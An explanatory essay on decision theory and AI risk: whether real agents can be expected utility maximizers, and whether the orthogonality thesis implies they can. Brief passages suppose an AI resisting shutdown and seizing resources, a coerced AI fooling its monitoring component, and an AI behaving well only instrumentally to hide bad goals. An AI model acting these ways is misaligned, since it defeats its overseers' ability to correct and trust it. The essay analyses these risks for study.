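# Can expected utility maximizers exist as real agents, and does it follow from the claim that an AI could be built with any goal?

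## Expected utility maximizers and the dispute over whether they are real

An expected utility maximizer is an idealized agent that always chooses an action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice. Economists have long used it to model rational consumers and investors, and writers on artificial intelligence later used it to model what a very capable AI system might be like. They disagree about whether any real person, animal or machine is or could be such an agent. One argument that such an agent could exist is that people pursue very different things and an AI could pursue almost anything, so an AI that maximizes expected utility ought to be possible too.

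### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent here is anything that chooses among options, though decision theorists usually have a deliberating person in mind. An outcome is one way things could turn out. A lottery is an option that leads to each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The prizes of a lottery can also be lotteries, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffles someone enters.

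A preference is a comparison between options. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains what an agent chooses, while a view popular among economists identifies it with the choices themselves, or with dispositions to make them.

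A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's ranking of outcomes determines only the order of these numbers. To get numbers that can meaningfully be multiplied by probabilities, we need to know how the agent chooses between lotteries.

### The four axioms and what they prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. Below, A, B and C can each be an outcome or a lottery, and {pA, (1−p)C} is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

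- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: the agent's ranking has no loops. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option that lies between them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which of them is better. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}.

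None of these axioms is trivial. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to answer "I can't compare them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just choices, the axiom is satisfied almost automatically, because someone who has to pick will pick something. If preferences are judgments, an agent may not have made the judgment, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational.

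The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with a circular ranking would pay for a series of trades that left it where it began, with less money. Continuity implies that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. Many people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny risk of death, even though they say they would never take such a risk for ten dollars. Many people also violate independence, which seems harmless in the abstract, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and they often stand by their answers.

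Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can describe them. The simplest version assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the plain lottery with the same overall probabilities. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a computer-checkable proof that the axioms are both sufficient and necessary for an expected utility function to exist.

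The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

### A worked example

Suppose someone prefers a concert (A) to a film (B) and a film to an evening at home (C). The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which leaves only u(B) to be determined.

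To find it, offer the agent a choice between the film for sure and a lottery that gives the concert with probability p and the evening at home otherwise. When p is close to 1 the agent takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 the agent takes the film. By continuity there is a value of p at which the agent is indifferent. By independence there is only one, because a higher chance of the concert is always better. Say the agent is indifferent when the lottery offers a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying at home. Then

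u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

That one answer is enough to settle how the agent must rank every other gamble over the three outcomes. Here are two:

| Gamble | Concert | Film | Home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.56 |
| Y | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.58 |

The agent prefers Y, although X offers five times the chance of the concert. The film for sure, at 0.6, beats them both.

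The axioms force this because the agent is indifferent between the film and a 60% chance of the concert, so independence lets us replace the film with that lottery in each gamble. Gamble X then gives a 50% + (10% × 60%) = 56% chance of the concert, and gamble Y gives 10% + (80% × 60%) = 58%, with an evening at home otherwise. The agent therefore prefers Y, which has the higher chance of the best outcome. The general proof works the same way. It reduces every lottery to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and uses that chance as the lottery's utility.

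The ranking of concert, film and home is not enough to determine whether X or Y is better. Setting u(B) = 0.1 preserves the ranking, but X then scores 0.51 and Y scores 0.18, so X wins instead of Y. Changing the scale does not affect which option wins. With utilities of 60, 40 and 10, which is 50u + 10 for the original u, X scores 38 and Y scores 39, so Y still wins.

### What the theorem leaves open

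The proof shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. Whether any actual person or machine satisfies the axioms is a separate, empirical question. The axioms are demanding because they apply to every lottery that could be made from the outcomes. There are infinitely many such lotteries, so no finite list of choices could confirm that an agent satisfies the axioms, although a single pair of choices can show that it does not.

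The proof also does not show that an agent who obeys the axioms calculates expected utilities. The person in the example may have chosen by feel throughout. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices fit some utility function, whatever goes on inside it. Such an agent can be called an as-if maximizer, while a procedural maximizer calculates expected utilities and acts on the result. People who argue about whether maximizers exist do not always make clear which kind they mean.

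Utility in this sense describes how an agent trades one outcome off against another, not how much pleasure the agent gets. Two people could have identical preferences over every lottery even if one finds the options anywhere from terrible to wonderful and the other finds them all rather bad. Utilities therefore give no basis for comparing one agent with another.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed lotteries with known probabilities, which real agents seldom face. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather records for the region, but still has to judge how far those records apply to the day in question. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for cases like this. In it, the agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine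 a single probability function, which one can read as the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point.

Savage's result comes closer to real decisions, but it requires, somewhat unrealistically, that the agent have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these assignments include acts nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

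### The sceptics and the any-goal objection

The dispute matters to forecasts of AI because, if advanced systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility, people can predict something about their behaviour before anyone builds them, as Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, consistent maximization would make a large class of goals deadly, whereas a "pseudo-agent", a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a maximizer, need not take every opportunity to advance it.

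DragonGod (2022), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, summarised the sceptical case in *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. DragonGod could not see why some researchers still treated the maximizer as the standard example of a dangerous AI. A utility function seems to require a fixed ranking of all outcomes, and DragonGod doubted that humans, animals or existing AI systems have one. People's preferences change with context, and they may not rank some options at all. DragonGod also cited a model by John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, in which an agent consists of several subagents with their own preferences. Such an agent can avoid exploitation even though no single utility function describes it as a whole.

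The rest of the case is that developers train AI systems rather than writing a utility function and installing it. On the view DragonGod favoured, reward during training strengthens particular ways of acting in particular situations, and the resulting system need not have reward, or any other single quantity, as its goal. DragonGod knew of no training method that selects for expected utility maximizers, and suspected that the only way to get a generally capable one might be to design it explicitly, which nobody knows how to do.

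DragonGod added that the most capable AI systems of the time were not agents. The leading models now work as agents, but the argument never depended on that claim, because an agent can pursue goals without being a maximizer. DragonGod did not infer that AI is safe. The post locates the danger in goal-directed systems that seek power, and humans show that a system can seek power without maximizing anything. DragonGod called the view "unsure" and warned that the post's wording might overstate DragonGod's confidence in it.

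The replies to DragonGod defended the focus on maximizers mostly on methodological grounds. One respondent thought that a maximizer might come close to being stable when it reflects on and modifies itself, which would make it a useful theoretical tool even if no one ever builds one. Another said maximizers get attention because there are no good formal models of goal-directed systems that assume less. A third thought DragonGod had not gone far enough and called utility theory itself a mistake, because the arguments for it assume that an agent stops caring about how things might have gone once it has observed how they went.

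None of these replies shows that a maximizer can exist. A more direct answer, the any-goal objection, tries to. What follows is a reconstruction, since its steps lie scattered over several texts and no one author need hold them all:

1. Humans have widely different goals.
2. An AI could be built with any of these goals, and with many more.
3. To have a goal is to maximize the expectation of some utility function.
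4. So expected utility maximizers can exist.

Steps 1 and 2 draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Armstrong defends the thesis in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*. DragonGod accepted that it might hold in theory, but denied that it holds for systems that people find by training.

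Even if every step is sound, it follows only that maximizers are possible. DragonGod wrote mostly about which systems training is likely to produce, and someone could accept step 4 and still expect never to encounter a maximizer. But the objection does count against the stronger sceptical claim that no real agent could be a maximizer.

Whether it succeeds against that claim depends mostly on step 3, the only step that connects the goals in steps 1 and 2 to the utility functions in the conclusion. Bales discusses a different connection, the argument that agents that fail to maximize are open to trades that guarantee a loss, so sophisticated agents will probably end up as maximizers. That is a prediction about capable agents, whereas step 3 is a claim about what it is to have a goal at all, and the concert-goer gives some reason to doubt it. Wanting to hear the concert is a goal by any ordinary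 standard. But a person can have that goal without having an exact probability, 60% or any other, at which a chance of the concert is worth exactly as much to them as the film, and without sticking to that figure in every other gamble where the film is a prize.

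## What it would mean for a real system to be an expected utility maximizer

Whether having a goal makes an agent an expected utility maximizer depends on what "maximizer" means. The word covers at least three properties, and a person, animal or machine can have any one of them without the other two.

### Three senses of "maximizer"

A concert-goer who chooses by feel, without calculating anything, can still be an as-if maximizer, because only the choices have to fit a utility function. The same person may no longer like concerts by next year.

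A procedural maximizer's choices may fit no utility function even though it calculates, because the calculation can go wrong. For example, a program that orders stock for a shop might simulate a hundred random weeks of sales for each possible order, average the utilities and pick the order with the highest average. The random weeks differ from run to run, so the program might choose A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. If it also rewrites its utility function every month in response to customers' complaints, it has no fixed goal either.

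A fixed-goal agent does everything for the sake of one final goal, which nothing inside it revises. An example is a collector who lives only to complete a set of stamps and never questions this. The collector might work by rules of thumb, and might take and refuse risks in the inconsistent pattern that Allais described. Those choices would not maximize the expected value of any utility function over the state of the collection. Whether an AI's goals would stay fixed is a separate dispute about training and self-modification.

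### A utility function for any behaviour

Without further restrictions, everything is an as-if maximizer. To see why, let a history be the full record of what an agent observes and does. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action after any history so far. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that π gives, and 0 otherwise.

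An agent that follows π is certain to produce a history with utility 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No other policy can do better, because U never exceeds 1, so the agent maximizes expected utility. The argument works for any π. If the agent tosses coins to decide what to do, we can count the results among its observations.

In an early version of *Learning what to value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) proved that any agent can be written as a maximizer of a utility function over histories. Dewey would have liked to show that all agents that maximize such a function, instead of a reward signal, share some characteristic behaviour. The proof implies that they share none, since every agent can be described this way.

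Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later used the construction to dispute a common argument that a superintelligent system would be rational, would therefore maximize expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal at our expense. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarizes Shah's objection as saying that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not imply having a goal.

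Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors. If we assign utility 1 to histories in which the robot twitches as the generator directs, and 0 to all others, the robot is a perfect maximizer. If it breaks down at noon, we say that its utility function assigned 1 to breaking down at noon. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would have reason to protect its motors, secure a power supply and stop anyone from switching it off. We can't predict any of this behavior from the trivial utility function, because we can't fill in its values without first finding out what the robot does. In the worked example, by contrast, three numbers were enough to determine the choice between infinitely many gambles.

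If outcomes can include the whole history, no two choices involve exactly the same options, so no behaviour can count as inconsistent. For example, Allais's pair of choices violates the independence axiom if the prizes are sums of money, but not if one of the prizes is "getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune".

We could even build a machine that simulates the twitching robot, assigns utility 1 to whatever the simulated robot does, and then does that. This machine technically assigns utilities and picks the highest, but we could delete the utilities without changing its behavior.

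On this reading, the conclusion of the any-goal objection is true, but it is equally true of stones. The claim is informative only if we restrict which utility functions count. Three such restrictions have had serious defenders.

### Utility over states of the world

One option is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at some moment, and not on what the agent does or the history that led to that state. The robot's twitching then has no utility in itself.

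A utility function can give every state the same number, and every agent maximizes such a function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes several similar cases, including a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. For these mice, wandering at random works as well as any plan. We therefore also have to require that the agent's options differ in utility.

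Circular trades can also be consistent with maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. No utility function over fruit alone fits these trades, but one that also covers money does if it ranks having less money above having more. To reject that function, we would have to see the trader pick up a coin, or assume that people like money.

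A thermostat looks roughly like a maximizer of the time a room spends near 20 degrees, given that it can only switch the heating on and off. It is not a very good one, because radiators stay warm after the heating goes off and a simple thermostat therefore overshoots. A maximizer would have switched the heating off sooner.

The moves of a strong chess program closely fit those of an expected utility maximizer that assigns 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss. But they fit only if the program's options are limited to legal moves. Chess programs do not search for ways to shut down other software and free up memory, even when the extra memory would help them win.

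People fit this description worst, even when they are rational, because they care how things come about. Someone may mind whether a friend earned some money or got it by breaking a promise, even if everything else about the two situations is now the same. This preference is about histories, and it is sensible. We could let the snapshot include memories and records of the past, but then the outcomes would again include the agent's own actions.

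Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that very capable agents will look like coherent maximizers, thinks Shah's construction misses the point. An agent could in principle value going round in circles above everything else, but evolution and AI training both select agents based on later outcomes, and strategies that go round in circles do badly. Yudkowsky concludes that the agents we meet will mostly behave as if they rank outcomes, because this selection removes unusual preferences about histories.

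This is a good reason to take the restricted reading seriously, and Shah agrees that a premise like this would support the conclusion that AI systems will have goals. But the premise is about how agents come into being, and the theorem does not establish it. Developers can also grade a system's actions as well as its results, for example by penalising a trading system for illegal trades. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the general tendency, we still need a way to tell whether a particular system is a maximizer.

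### A utility function shorter than the behaviour

Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximizer. This test does not depend on banning histories. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and selects the actual one is much longer and predicts no better.

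He also suggests a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your best way of predicting it. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is much faster to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they should not conclude that it will take over the world. The shortest-program version does not depend on the observer's ignorance. It does depend on the choice of programming language, but switching languages changes the program's length by at most a fixed number of symbols.

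The thermostat fails the shortest-program test, because "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is shorter than any utility function combined with a model of the room. A strong chess program probably passes. The best short description of a person would surely mention what the person wants, but it would also have to mention habits, moods and mistakes. Fernandez allows that the details of expected utility may not matter much, and that something like preferences plus a reasonably accurate model of the world may be enough. The shortest-program test then tests whether a system has goals, and a system can pass it without having consistent attitudes to risk.

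MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a related idea into a number. Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and heads towards it 80% of the time. They model how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of success, keeping its behaviour otherwise as random as possible. Then they take the model that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with blind guessing:

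score = average of ln(probability the model gave to the mouse's actual move) − ln(½).

The best model here gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

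In a small simulated world with a cliff to avoid, an agent's score for pursuing a target fell as the researchers made its moves more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played optimally. More ways of behaving now led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The trivial utility function returns if the outcomes include the agent's own moves. Every agent that does not randomize then gets the top score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. They avoid the problem by measuring against other variables, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score still depends on which variables someone thought to measure. Two nearly identical agents can also get very different scores if one early difference leads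 them into different surroundings.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score how goal-directed a policy is. One score is the probability of getting the policy by solving a problem with randomly chosen rewards, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate scores of this kind on 10,000 small simulated problems. The most useful clue was whether the agent stayed put, which more goal-directed policies did less.

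A further test is closer to the fixed-goal sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, reports that Chiappetta and Mahari assess whether a system keeps a stable goal when its situation is ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system could do very well on this test and still accept and refuse gambles in no consistent pattern.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can identify the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now or just relief from hunger. All of these goals fit its runs through the maze, and they would lead to different behavior only if somebody changed the maze. This seems to me more a reason to test a proposed utility function in new situations than to give up on finding one.

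### A utility function inside the system

The remaining option is to define a maximizer by its internal workings, so that a system qualifies only if it contains something that works as a utility function and causes its choices. This excludes the machine that simulates the twitching robot, because its utilities don't affect its choices.

A thermostat contains a target temperature, and turning the dial changes what it does. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even home thermostats contain a simple model of their environment. But an ordinary thermostat only checks the measured temperature against its setting, without comparing the expected results of switching on and switching off.

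A traditional chess program passes much more clearly. It looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible. If a programmer changes the scoring so that bishops count for more than queens, the program starts giving up queens to save bishops. For endgames with few pieces, however, programmers can replace the search and scoring with a stored table that lists a best move for every position. The table's moves would fit the same utility function just as well, even though the table contains no utilities.

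Nobody knows where to look for goals in people and animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work that found brain activity in mice tracking progress through a task, which suggests that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. They also looked for goals in artificial networks by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not directly encode goals.

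The failure might lie with the classifiers, so it is weak support for that conclusion. Xu and Rivera had some success with a classifier applied to a language model's internal activity. It could distinguish whether the model was graded during training on every piece of each text or on only one randomly chosen piece. But detecting how a model was trained falls far short of finding a utility function in it.

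Katja Grace (2021) answered Shah along these lines in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, and not just on whether an observer can make sense of its behaviour. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that she had not said what those preferences are. She came closest when she suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo objects that no one has explained what it means for a real-world agent to be a coherent maximizer. He had proposed two definitions himself in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), but later added a note that he was no longer confident they were useful.

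Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. Health points are clearly related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but nobody knows what they correspond to in a body. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that such theorems would still be a great advance if they helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

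I think the complaint is right about people and about neural networks that nobody designed in detail. It is much weaker for the chess program, because a programmer can point to the line of code that does the scoring.

### Are utilities real?

How much a system's internal workings matter depends partly on what utilities are, which philosophers disagree about. Some think beliefs and desires are inner states that cause our behavior. Others follow Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a system *really* has a utility function if one predicts its behavior very well.

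The choices of someone who maximizes expected utility fit equally well with maximizing a different quantity, calculated by a different rule. In the concert-goer's case, we can replace the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 with the scores 10, 3.98 and 1, which are 10 raised to the power of each utility. We then raise each score to the power of its probability and multiply the results, instead of multiplying each score by its probability and adding. Gamble X comes to 3.63, gamble Y to 3.80 and the film for sure to 3.98. This is the same order that expected utility gives, and the two rules will agree on every other set of gambles too.

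If utilities are only descriptions, both accounts are correct and we can use whichever is more convenient. "Maximize expected utility" is then also odd advice, because people who satisfy the axioms already do, and people who violate them have no utility function to maximize. A realist must hold that at most one of the two accounts matches what happens in the concert-goer's head, and needs evidence other than choices to tell which, if either, does.

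Rajcic and Søgaard argue that if ascribing goals is only a way of predicting behaviour, then a score for goal-directedness describes how well somebody's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. But there is a practical reason to care about what causes the behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI with bad goals may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable.

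### A sense worth arguing about

We do not have to settle what utilities are in order to make the claim non-trivial. From here on, a maximizer is an as-if maximizer that also meets these conditions:

- Someone can say what counts as an outcome before seeing how the agent chooses, and the agent's options differ in utility.
- The utility function, together with the agent's beliefs, is much shorter than a list of what the agent does.
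- The same utility function keeps fitting in situations that nobody used to find it.

Outcomes may include actions such as breaking a promise, so a system can care about how things come about and still be an expected utility maximizer. A maximizer that also calculates expected utilities is called a "procedural maximizer".

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the range of situations considered. The table of chess endgames meets them for the positions it covers, if we treat it as believing that its opponent will play perfectly. Because chess has no dice, the table only has to rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Similar tables exist for the last stage of backgammon, where dice matter, and a program that uses one always makes the move with the best chance of winning. Maximizers in this sense therefore exist over a very narrow range of situations. The sceptics doubt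 that an agent could meet the conditions across a range closer to the one a person faces.

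## From diverse human goals to AI with any goal

Step 1 of the any-goal objection, that humans have widely different goals, is hard to dispute as an everyday observation. Nearly all the debate is about step 2, that people could build an AI with any of these goals and many others. Step 2 depends on the orthogonality thesis, which writers have defended in versions of very different strength.

### The thesis and the goals it leaves out

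Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The search for a good plan works the same way whatever the goal, so an extremely intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His thesis says that "more or less" any combination is possible, which allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

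Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because his thesis covers only planning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other final goal. This includes impossible goals, such as disproving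 a law of logic, because an agent can pursue a goal it can't achieve.

Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Being an expected utility maximizer requires much more, because it also depends on how the agent chooses between gambles, which the test doesn't cover.

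### What human variety supports

Armstrong's first evidence is that intelligent people differ in their politics and morals. Scientists have been left-wing (Oppenheimer) and right-wing (von Neumann), humanitarian (Darwin) and vindictive (Newton), and a few, such as the bomber Ted Kaczynski, have done evil. Their intelligence does not seem to have had much influence on their ethics. Humanity as a whole includes religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". Armstrong argues that if even one person has ever had a goal, we could build an AI with the same goal, provided we can build human-level AI at all. At the extreme, we could do this by copying that person's mind into a computer.

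The copying argument is strong, but it proves less than it seems to, because a copied mind has all of the original's goals. The accountant's copy might also miss its friends and dread being switched off, so copying would not produce an AI that wants only tidy accounts.

Another problem is that part of the diversity in step 1 may be in instrumental goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Armstrong observes that people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final goals. People walk dogs, solve equations and assemble cars, often for money or for the sake of someone they love.

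Humans are also not a representative sample of possible minds. Bostrom describes all human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. If such similar brains can support such different goals, goals can't depend very closely on the general design of the brain. But these brains also share a background of hunger, fear and attachment, and we can't learn from humans alone whether a mind could be intelligent without it. Human variety makes it plausible that an AI could have any human goal, but Armstrong needs a further argument to show that it could have any goal at all.

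### Armstrong's ways of widening the range

He suggests several ways to create AIs with unusual goals. Developers could start with a human-like AI and reward it for becoming more extreme in one trait, such as saintliness. They could run societies of fast AIs under unusual social pressures. More speculatively, they could take the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replace the goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

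Another construction turns instrumental goals into final ones. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes to put the gunman and the victim into one machine. One part is a human-level AI that wants above all to survive. The other part measures progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the AI if progress is poor. The measuring part can be quite unintelligent, as long as it can tell whether things are going well. A gentler version replaces the gunman with an employer who rewards the AI through an internal channel.

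This would work for any goal that a simple program can measure, but the threatened part does not want G, so it would have reason to fool the measuring part if it could. Armstrong expects that a human-like victim would soon adopt the goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but a less human-like one might not. That hardly matters on his informal test, because the machine as a whole still reaches G from many starting points. It matters more for the any-goal objection, because the two parts' preferences may not combine into a single utility function.

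The remaining constructions build on agents that already exist. An anti-agent has the single goal of thwarting some other agent, as a vengeful person might keep ravaging an enemy's country after the enemy has died. Two agents with different goals could also merge into one if they had a procedure for negotiating a joint goal. Armstrong thinks the merged agent would lose little intelligence, since committees of two can work very well. Developers could also add random errors to an agent's program, then use evolution to restore the lost intelligence while keeping some of the change in its goals.

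### What a denier must accept

Armstrong also tries to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal G:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and vast resources.
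- A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so itself, acting as one large agent.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning would train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and for paperclips they are. If a powerful and truthful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we made paperclips, we would make a lot of them. But the later claims all follow from the first, as he acknowledges, so they illustrate how strong it is but aren't separate evidence against it. Someone who denies the thesis also needs the claims to hold for only one goal G, and the list is much less persuasive when G is a goal that no human could state or check.

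Armstrong then asks whether the process of building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might filter out some goals. He calls "convergence" the view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Against this view, he quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. His main objection is that designers who have goal G will try to preserve it, so convergence requires them to fail almost every time, even when they know about the danger and take precautions. Their failures would also all have to lead to the same few goals, although sloppy work might just as easily make AI goals more varied.

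This counts against convergence much more than against incompleteness, the weaker view that large categories of goals are impossible for an AI to have. Armstrong argues against both views using an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. A human-level AI with goal G could ask it what each available action would lead to, then take the action that best achieves G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that such a system could exist must claim either that an Oracle is impossible to build or that agents with the wrong goals would somehow be unable to get its predictions.

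### Agents as tractable as their goals

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article edited by Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for every tractable goal (one that is computationally feasible to work towards), there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, the agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. In Arbital's words, "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

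The supporting argument uses a hypothetical case in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a better plan. An agent that simply wants paperclips has to solve the same problems, so it should be able to do at least as well as we would for pay. By contrast, no payment would help us make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and the thesis does not imply that any agent could.

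The strong form of the thesis could turn out to be false. Under it, pursuing a goal is only as hard as finding actions that achieve the goal. If agents found it especially hard to keep wanting paperclips, or to build successors that want them, that would count against it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a weaker version, in which an agent with an unusual goal need only be half as efficient as its rivals. He would call that version "very likely", but he thought 99% confidence in even that version was far too high. He also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, and he took seriously the possibility that powerful systems can stably pursue only goals defined over their own sense data.

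A cruder argument is that the space of possible minds is so vast that some mind must want paperclips. Arbital raises the objection that, by the same reasoning, some mind must believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and grants that, to a sceptic, the size of the space supports only a very weak version of the thesis. But wanting paperclips would not stop an agent from predicting how many a factory will produce, whereas a false belief about arithmetic would spoil its predictions.

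### From possible to likely

Four claims often go under the same name:

| Claim about a goal G | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some possible agent is highly intelligent and has G | A proof that the two cannot go together |
| Such an agent need be no more complicated than G requires | A goal that is easy to pursue for pay but hard to hold for its own sake |
| People could build one | A barrier that every feasible method of development runs into |
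| A highly intelligent AI is as likely to have G as any other goal | Any tendency for intelligent AIs to have some goals more than others |

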